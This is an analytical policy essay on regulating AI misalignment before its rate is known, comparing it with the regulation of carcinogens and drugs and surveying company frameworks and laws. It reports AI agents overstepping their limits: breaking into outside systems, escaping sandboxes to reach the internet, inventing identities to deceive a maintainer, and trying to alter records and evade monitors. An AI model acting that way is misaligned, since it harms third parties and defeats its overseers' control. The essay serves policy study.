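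It would be a mistake to use this analogy to put misalignment in one of IARC's classes. IARC can check animal results against known human carcinogens, but nobody has compiled a similar record for AI showing how many kinds of misbehaviour seen in staged tests later appeared in use. AI also has no accepted equivalent of the ten key characteristics of carcinogens.

In some respects, the AI evidence is better than the medical evidence. Researchers can run a staged test on the same model that people will use, so they need not extrapolate from rats to humans. A case report about an AI agent also leaves less doubt about cause than one about a drug. When logs show an agent creating false identities to deceive a software maintainer, there is no background rate of such events to subtract, though it may still be unclear which part of the training or set-up led the agent to do it.

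In other respects, the evidence on AI is worse than the evidence on chemicals. AI models can detect that they are being tested, and they change from one year to the next. Misbehaviour is also harder to define than cancer. Pathologists sometimes disagree about a tumour, but whether an agent misbehaved can depend on what its user had permitted, and Transluce's researchers could not always tell.

### Are the findings staged or anecdotal?

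The most developed criticism of this research came from inside AISI, a year before AISI's own incident. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argued that the ape researchers attributed human traits to their animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. It warned that research on scheming could repeat these mistakes.

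Research on ape language gives some reason to take this warning seriously. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee called Nim, who seemed to be combining signs into sentences. In 1979, after studying video recordings, Terrace's team concluded that Nim was often copying or responding to his teachers' signs. Similarly, a researcher who writes a story with an obvious opportunity for blackmail may be prompting the behaviour the test is meant to discover.

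This criticism applies only partly to the incidents of 2026. AISI and OpenAI created the conditions, including some impossible tasks, but nobody scripted the agents to invent false identities or set up a message board. The Medicare case did not begin with a hacking task, and the coding sessions came from people's ordinary work.

The evidence also does not depend on attributing human traits to models. An agent that uses unauthorised means is misaligned whether or not it has anything like an intention, and investigators can establish what it did from the record of its actions. Investigators sometimes attribute such traits anyway. METR writes that agents often expressed great excitement on finding the message board, and quotes one whose chain of thought began "OH MY GOD!". Those words are poor evidence of excitement, because the system was trained on text by people who write that way.

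The criticism that the evidence is anecdotal is harder to dismiss. Investigators choose which quotations to publish, and a striking one can make a rare behaviour seem typical. Random samples and full counts are a good remedy. METR, for instance, drew 30 agents' records at random and found that nine of those agents had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. Transluce counted cases across thousands of sessions. But a verified anecdote is enough to show that something can happen, so the criticism weakens claims about how common misalignment is more than it weakens the claim that misalignment is a hazard.

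The lack of a theory of when agents misbehave remains a serious weakness, because without one nobody can tell which real uses resemble AISI's test, and so nobody can estimate f in the formula above. OpenAI's review suggests that agents go out of bounds when they face an apparently impossible task and have no acceptable way to give up. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same model solvable and unsolvable versions of a task, with and without the option to report failure. If misbehaviour were concentrated in the unsolvable tasks without that option, a developer could estimate f by counting how often its users set tasks like that.

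## Which AI rules and company policies already act on a demonstrated hazard

In 2026 nobody had a usable figure for how often serious misalignment occurred in deployment, but companies and governments still had to decide how to respond to it. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice that year. The European Commission gained the power to have a model taken off the market, and California's new law required developers to report certain dangerous incidents. Most of the written rules cover what a model can do, though, and OpenAI's two pauses went beyond what its written thresholds required.

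### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide when a model needs extra safeguards against severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It closely tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research.

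OpenAI sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each category of risk. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI committed to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also committed to having safeguards during development, and to halting further development until it has specified what those safeguards should be.

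OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The evidence comes mostly from automated tests, but the group can ask for more, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous abilities. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody may later find a better way to use it.

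The thresholds resemble IARC's classes in that they concern what a model can do, so OpenAI does not need to know how often anyone will use it to do harm. OpenAI has also applied them before it was sure a model had reached them. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the classification as precautionary.

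OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says the company could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a stronger claim, calling it the first model that "hits" High (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

In both cases OpenAI in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a model as High unless the evidence showed otherwise. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the 2025 decision as the kind of precaution other developers should copy. That seems right as far as it goes, but the measures also imposed fairly little burden. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that sent suspicious requests to an older, less capable model, and the company expected this to affect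 a very small part of its traffic. Weak evidence can justify a measure this light, but withholding the model would have needed a better case.

### Where misalignment fits in

OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. The harm must be severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

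OpenAI puts several kinds of misalignment that fall short of this standard on a second list, called Research Categories. They include sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, and undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving its overseers or planting flaws in security code. OpenAI says the items on this list either need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, or do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers.

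A hazard can therefore miss the stricter list because it is hard to measure. IARC, by contrast, will classify an agent even if nobody knows its potency. Misalignment still has some effect on OpenAI's decisions. If a model is already High or Critical in another area, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would withstand any tendency it has found in the model to undermine them. A model that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. But a model of modest ability would not cross any threshold, however often it misled its users.

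### Astra and the first Critical rating

OpenAI first acted on the Critical threshold in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and required monitoring wherever Astra worked as an agent.

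By 1 September OpenAI had firmer evidence, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored perfectly on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI wrote a second test using 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI rated the model Critical, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's broad release two days later.

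OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning. The company says that the safeguards were sufficient by then and that a Critical rating was never meant to be a permanent ban. It had restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and in a set of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, OpenAI was writing the standard at about the same time as it applied it. In 2025 it had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

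OpenAI did test for misalignment before the release. It gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. In the tests simulating the original evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack 56% of the time, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests. By the rule of three, no attempts in 30 tests would still be consistent with a rate of up to 10%, even if Astra did not recognise any of them as tests.

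### The pauses after the incidents

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the attack and the early results from Astra as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August.

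When OpenAI resumed work, it required more monitoring. Automated detectors now check all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the staff responsible, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a small precautionary rule, since unresolved doubt is enough reason to stop. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, which gives a rough value for part of C in the break-even formula.

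OpenAI's second pause in training began in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and some succeeded. According to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, these agents found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

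The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

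The September pause worked much like a provisional measure, but during it OpenAI gathered much more evidence about whether its barriers would hold than about how often a model would try to get past them. No outside body had to agree that the barriers were now good enough.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had described the original Astra as its most aligned model to date. The company thus appears to have acted on a hazard seen in tests, without a measurement of how often it would occur in public use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with alignment tests before public release.

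### What Anthropic gave up and what it did anyway

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It instead publishes plans for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

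OpenAI's framework contains a related exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own, as long as it publicly announces the reduction, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer. Both policies therefore make a company's response to a hazard depend partly on what its rivals do. A drug regulator doesn't have this problem because it can suspend every maker's version of a drug at once.

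Anthropic stopped some work that summer after its models broke into the systems of three organisations during evaluations. In a post on 31 August, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The weaker pledge did not prevent a pause, but it gave the company more freedom to decide whether to have one.

### The European Union's powers

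The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require officials to estimate the probability of harm before they act under its articles on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act's definition of risk, read strictly, might suggest otherwise, because it combines the probability of harm with its severity, much as toxicologists do.

Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission's AI Office can then demand documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, either because the information it has is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers associated with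 the most capable models.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. Where necessary and appropriate, it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may first offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. These measures are formally requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers have been enforceable since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

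No court has decided how much evidence makes a concern substantiated. A developer could argue, as opponents of the benzene limit did in the United States, that nobody had estimated the risk. The Commission could cite *Pfizer* in reply, in which the EU's court accepted a ban based on data that adequately supported the concern. The Commission seems to have the stronger argument, because "concern" would be an odd word for a measured rate. Article 93 sets no date for reviewing a restriction, so a model could stay off the market for a long time without anyone gathering more evidence.

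The Commission has begun by requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

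The European Commission has sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents of that summer. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relies on a Euronews report, says the Commission had found the companies' voluntary accounts inadequate. At that point the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October and that the requests followed the panel's advice. The article does not mention a formal alert.

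The Act may not apply to these incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the attack on Hugging Face falls outside it. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but would apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. If the courts reject that reading, the Commission would have little power over a model that its developer never releases, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

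Staffing may be the more immediate limit. The unit that would evaluate models had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If an evaluation takes them many months, the developer could replace the model before it ends.

### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety plan, review it at least once a year and follow it, but it gives officials no power to stop a model. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Catastrophic risk means the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

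Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds. Three require harm to have happened already:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and this leads to death or injury
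- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury

The fourth is the only one that covers misalignment before anyone is hurt. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". So if a model deceives researchers in a test built to see whether it will, the developer does not have to report the result as an incident.

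The exclusion has a sensible reason. Without it, a company that tested its models thoroughly would have to file more reports than one that hardly tested them, and might decide to test less. But the exclusion also means the state may not hear about a hazard until it appears somewhere else, although the published safety plans and summaries may reveal some of it.

The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. The Hugging Face attack took place in an evaluation of hacking, and it would be hard to claim that OpenAI designed that evaluation to elicit deception of OpenAI itself. Some agents' attempts to alter their own records might count as deceiving the developer, but the company is the first to judge whether they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The intrusion into the Australian Medicare website is harder to bring under the law because it injured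 nobody and the main misconduct was directed at an outsider rather than the developer. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. A shorter deadline helps officials only if the developer has noticed the incident, and OpenAI took about two months to discover what its model had done to the Australian websites.

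### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding. An auditor could still help, because in most of the decisions described above the developer collected and judged the evidence itself. How much it helps will depend on what it can see and whether it can publish an unwelcome finding.

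### The missing classification

No AI body classifies hazards the way IARC classifies carcinogens. The EU's scientific panel comes closest because its members are independent and can issue alerts. But each alert concerns a particular model, and the panel has no published scale for grading the evidence for a hazard, such as evidence that agents trained in a certain way will attack outsiders. The UK's AISI tests models but doesn't classify hazards. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave it access.

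Proposition 65 refers to IARC's classifications of carcinogens. AI laws have no equivalent list to refer to, so each regulator must establish the hazard for itself or accept the developer's account. That account is written by employees whose managers decide how to act on it. This conflict of interest would bar them from drafting an IARC evaluation.

The table compares the main instruments.

| Instrument | Trigger | Evidence that suffices | Who decides | What follows | Review |
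|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Dangerous capability | Tests; in two cases, inability to rule it out | OpenAI's leadership | Safeguards before release | When OpenAI learns something significant |
| OpenAI, Critical | More extreme capability | Tests and expert assessment | OpenAI's leadership | Safeguards during development; a halt until OpenAI specifies them | Astra released 27 days after the first warning |
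| OpenAI's 2026 pauses | Incidents, plus early results from Astra in the summer | Records of what agents did | OpenAI | Training stopped, then resumed under tighter controls | After two weeks and after 11 days |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Dangerous capability | The company's own risk reports | Anthropic | Safeguards; no firm pledge to pause | Through new reports |
| EU AI Act, Articles 90–92 | Suspected risk at EU level, or insufficient information | A reasoned alert, or gaps in the developer's answers | The Commission's AI Office | Requests for information; evaluation of the model | No fixed date |
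| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Concern about a systemic risk | For an order to reduce a risk, a "serious and substantiated concern" | The Commission | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | No fixed date |
| California SB 53 | Harm, or deception outside a test designed for it | The developer's knowledge of an incident | The developer, subject to penalties | A report to the state | Safety plan reviewed yearly |
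| New York RAISE Act | A safety incident | The developer's knowledge of an incident | The developer, subject to penalties | A report within 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |
| White House accord | None; the commitments are standing ones | Not applicable | The companies | Internal controls and an external auditor | Left to the companies and their auditors |

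## The case for and against acting on misalignment before its rate is known

AI agents have attacked outside systems, and nobody knows how often they would do so in ordinary use. A government that acts now may impose rules that do little good, while one that waits for a measured rate may get it only after serious damage. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by scientists from many countries under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Hardly anyone denies that the dilemma exists, but people disagree about which mistake is worse and how much a government can do that would impose little burden if it proved unnecessary.

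### Calls for evidence as a way to delay

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that industries have often called for more evidence to postpone regulation. They print three quotations urging caution, without names, and ask the reader to guess the sources. The quotations are hard to tell apart, though one is from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another is from someone opposing action on climate change in 1990, and the third is from a 2024 letter by members of Congress against a Californian AI bill. They also report that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for "evidence-based" AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies.

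A high bar for evidence can mislead even when everyone is honest, because researchers study what is easy to measure and a clean record reassures people. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successful flights are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

The comparison with tobacco has a weakness. By 1965, large studies had compared smokers with non-smokers, so the industry was disputing a rate that scientists had already measured. Nobody has measured the rate of serious misalignment, so it is accurate to say that the evidence on it is thin. A list of cases in which industry was wrong to ask for more evidence also doesn't show how often such requests were reasonable.

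Casper and colleagues partly meet this objection by separating substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. Their 15 suggestions include registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, only one of seven jurisdictions, the EU, had enacted a duty to report incidents.

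Supporters of acting before the rate of misalignment is known may underrate the burden of reporting rules, since paperwork that OpenAI would barely notice can occupy much of a small company's staff. More importantly, their argument is a good one for making developers document and report what they find, but a much weaker one for taking a model off the market.

### Rates that go out of date

Someone who wants to act early can also argue that a government that insists on a reliable rate for the current model may wait indefinitely, because developers replace models so quickly and a new model may behave differently. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal similarly argues that a trend line fitted to the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of catastrophe, but would describe today's systems rather than the ones people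 are worried about.

But hazard findings go out of date too. Newer models have behaved well in some tests that their predecessors failed. If an old model's rate of misbehaviour is a poor guide to how its successor will behave, the finding that it misbehaved at all may also be a poor guide, and a ban based on that finding could apply to a newer model that does not misbehave.

Still, a measured rate goes out of date faster than evidence that the hazard exists. The rate can change by a factor of ten when a developer adjusts the training or the safeguards. The hazard is likely to last as long as its cause, and developers still train agents by rewarding success at hard tasks. This is a stronger argument for rules about how developers train and test agents than for orders against particular models.

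### Harm that nobody can undo

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already obliges governments to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they read as forbidding governments to postpone preventive measures when delay may have irreversible consequences. They accept that most experts who warn of extinction do not claim that its probability is high, but they consider it enough that the risk is not zero and the loss would be permanent.

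The same reasoning applies to smaller harms. If an agent publishes a hospital's records, nobody can make them private again. A government that waits to act until it knows the rate is waiting for enough of these cases to happen that the rate can be estimated.

Critics can reply that "not zero" is far too low a standard, because almost any new technology would meet it. In *Pfizer*, the EU's court refused to let authorities act on a purely hypothetical risk, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. Investigators have observed agents breaking into systems and deceiving people to finish a task, but extinction would require several further steps that nobody has observed. The incidents are still somewhat relevant to the fear of extinction, since an agent that escaped human control would probably have to evade its monitors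 first, and some agents have tried to do that. But they justify strong measures against break-ins more clearly than they justify a halt to AI development.

### The developer keeps the records

Measuring a rate of misalignment would require logs that only the developer holds. Casper and colleagues report that after Microsoft released Bing Chat in 2023 and it threatened some users, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind it. They also quote a legal guide that warns engineers against putting safety concerns in emails, because an opposing lawyer may later show them to a jury. If a government promises to act only on a measured rate, a developer can avoid regulation by not measuring it.

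In 2026, OpenAI let METR examine the records of the Hugging Face attack, though on OpenAI's terms. When a developer does keep records secret, that is arguably a reason to demand them, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Drug regulators also rely on data from manufacturers, and they address this by making disclosure compulsory.

A government can act before the rate is known by imposing a restriction that lifts when the developer supplies adequate data. This gives the developer a reason to measure the rate quickly. European regulators did this with ranitidine when they told companies what they would have to show to end the suspension. Such a restriction is fair only if the regulator says in advance what data would be adequate, and nobody has agreed on that for AI agents.

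### Probabilities that nobody can check

The best-known case against restriction comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters can't rely on past cases, because none are comparable. They can't calculate the probability from theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, because nobody has an adequate theory. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median among specialist forecasters was 0.38%.

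We can't settle who is right by comparing forecasters' records. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show, on a standard scoring rule, that the first is better. Someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can therefore keep an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of such estimates, since a government owes the public a justification that reasonable people could accept.

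This argument is strong for extinction but much weaker for the misalignment seen so far. There are past cases of break-ins by agents, and Transluce counted milder misbehaviour in thousands of real sessions. A regulator using a break-even rate also needs only a range, and sometimes even a very wide one is enough to decide. One reader commented under the essay that the uncertainty also affects the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

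In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suggests reporting what is known without forcing it into one probability. He imagines a six-sided die with three sides visible, one marked with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a star on one side of six, which he calls a Belief of 1/6. It rules out a star on two sides, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, which would conceal that half of the die is unknown.

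An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe may likewise have solid evidence on both sides or almost none on either. In Lohn's example, the Plausibility is 25% with solid evidence and 99.7% with almost none. He also cites a study in which models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and notes that experts still don't know when a model would deceive. For misalignment, the method would show strong evidence that agents can attack outsiders but little evidence of how often they will. It doesn't determine what a regulator should do about a danger with low Belief and high Plausibility, so somebody still has to weigh the consequences.

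### Newsom's veto and the laws he has signed since

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, so it would have covered a large model doing trivial work and missed a small one in a dangerous setting. But he also wrote that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

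The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied in a California State Senate press release that it was "patently absurd" to suggest the bill lacked an empirical basis. Casper and colleagues argue that thresholds based on computing power are the only practical option until governments can evaluate models themselves, at least for rules that mainly require paperwork. Newsom's objection seems fair for strict duties but is less persuasive for registration, where the worst result of a badly drawn threshold is unnecessary paperwork.

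Newsom has since signed several laws that should produce the evidence he asked for. One is SB 53, which the California Governor's Office (2026) says other states have copied. On 9 September 2026 he signed two auditing bills. One sponsor said industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813, California's laws on AI auditing, requires a developer to have an audit, so the headline of Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* is misleading. The article explains that AB 1405 makes auditors register, while SB 813 lets the state accredit independent organisations to do the checking. A developer that passes an audit may face less legal liability for harm. SB 813's sponsor said in a California State Senate press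 release that the law carried out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international standards for AI were still developing. This is a version of the argument for waiting, but it is a weak objection to a voluntary scheme, because auditors have to start work before anyone can learn which standards are useful.

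Nine days later, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also raises the possibility of placing accredited inspectors inside the leading AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. The bill he vetoed would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, so he has moved some way towards it. The evidence changed in those two years, and his shift is what one would expect if he had meant what he said about evidence.

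### Lost benefits and less careful rivals

Sunstein objects to strong precaution because a restriction can do harm by taking away something useful. Kapoor and Narayanan developed this objection for AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later lifted those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

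Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions on AI would work for long. They estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. If a government suspends a closely monitored model, some of its users may switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks from any source, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software.

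Much of their argument concerns misuse and applies less well to misalignment. They object that limits on AI companies burden people who did nothing wrong in order to stop a few criminals. But when an agent breaks into a website that its user never asked it to attack, the company that built it is an obvious party to hold responsible. A delay of a few months may also be worthwhile if developers use it to fix the fault, and OpenAI improved its safeguards during much shorter pauses.

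The problem of less careful rivals is harder to answer. A rule that covers every company selling in a large market reduces it, but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The problem is also a reason to prefer measures that leave the careful developer's product attractive to users.

The two camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which all resemble items on Casper and colleagues' list. Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, called for governments to make reducing uncertainty a leading aim of policy.

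### Discouraging developers from looking

A rule triggered by published hazards might leave regulators with less evidence. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a new test will reveal a dangerous tendency in its model, and that the finding would lead to a delay costing $100 million. The test then has an expected cost of $30 million in addition to its price. The company may reasonably decide not to run it, and can honestly tell a regulator who asks that it knows of no such tendency. Under the Delaney Clause, food companies had a similar incentive to attack animal experiments.

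Casper and colleagues argue that companies already have this incentive, since lawyers warn them against recording dangers even where no rule requires action on them. They would make the tests and their documentation compulsory. In the example, a regulator could remove the advantage of not looking by imposing the same delay on any untested model. Outside testing by bodies such as the UK's AISI would also help, because the developer could not prevent the discovery.

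A weakness of compulsory testing is that a company can run the test badly. An inspector can check whether a company tested its model, but it is much more difficult to judge whether the engineers made a serious effort to get it to misbehave. The most informative research on misalignment has come from people who wanted to find it. Regulators should therefore be careful about punishing developers merely for finding a hazard, and should reserve the heaviest penalties for developers who conceal what they find.

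### Amodei, Zuckerberg and the US administration

The people with most influence over AI in the United States mostly argued in 2026 about who should check the developers. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello. If he is right about their speed, a government that waits to know the rate of misalignment before it starts to legislate will act very late. OpenAI backed California's auditing bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do, according to Xinhua.

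Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke at the White House in September when the companies signed their voluntary accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he described several layers of auditing and stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. Audits can build that confidence only if outsiders can see when a model fails an audit.

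President Trump does not share the fear that people could lose control of AI and says its development can't be held back, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up Trump's terms to AI companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

His administration has nevertheless asked for controls on misalignment without waiting for a rate. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also agreed to announce, by the same date, how they would monitor the alignment of their models and keep them from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". That wording closely matches the incidents of the summer. The companies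 promised minimum standards for these controls by the end of January 2027, but the accord remains voluntary. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

### How far the comparison with drugs and carcinogens holds

The history of medicines and chemicals supports early action in some cases, but AI models differ from both in ways that affect the decision.

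A developer may be able to correct a fault in a model within weeks, whereas nobody can change benzene so that it stops causing leukaemia. This makes a suspension less disruptive, because it need not last long, but it also weakens the case for one, because the developer may be able to fix the model while people keep using it. However, retraining can teach a model to behave well only when it recognises a test, which leaves the hazard in place and makes it harder to detect. A regulator should therefore want evidence from real use before accepting that the developer has fixed the fault.

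Developers can also monitor a model more closely than doctors can monitor patients taking a drug, because they can continuously record every action their agents take and stop some actions partway through. This favours monitoring a model over suspending it, and makes it harder for a developer to use ignorance of the misalignment rate as an excuse.

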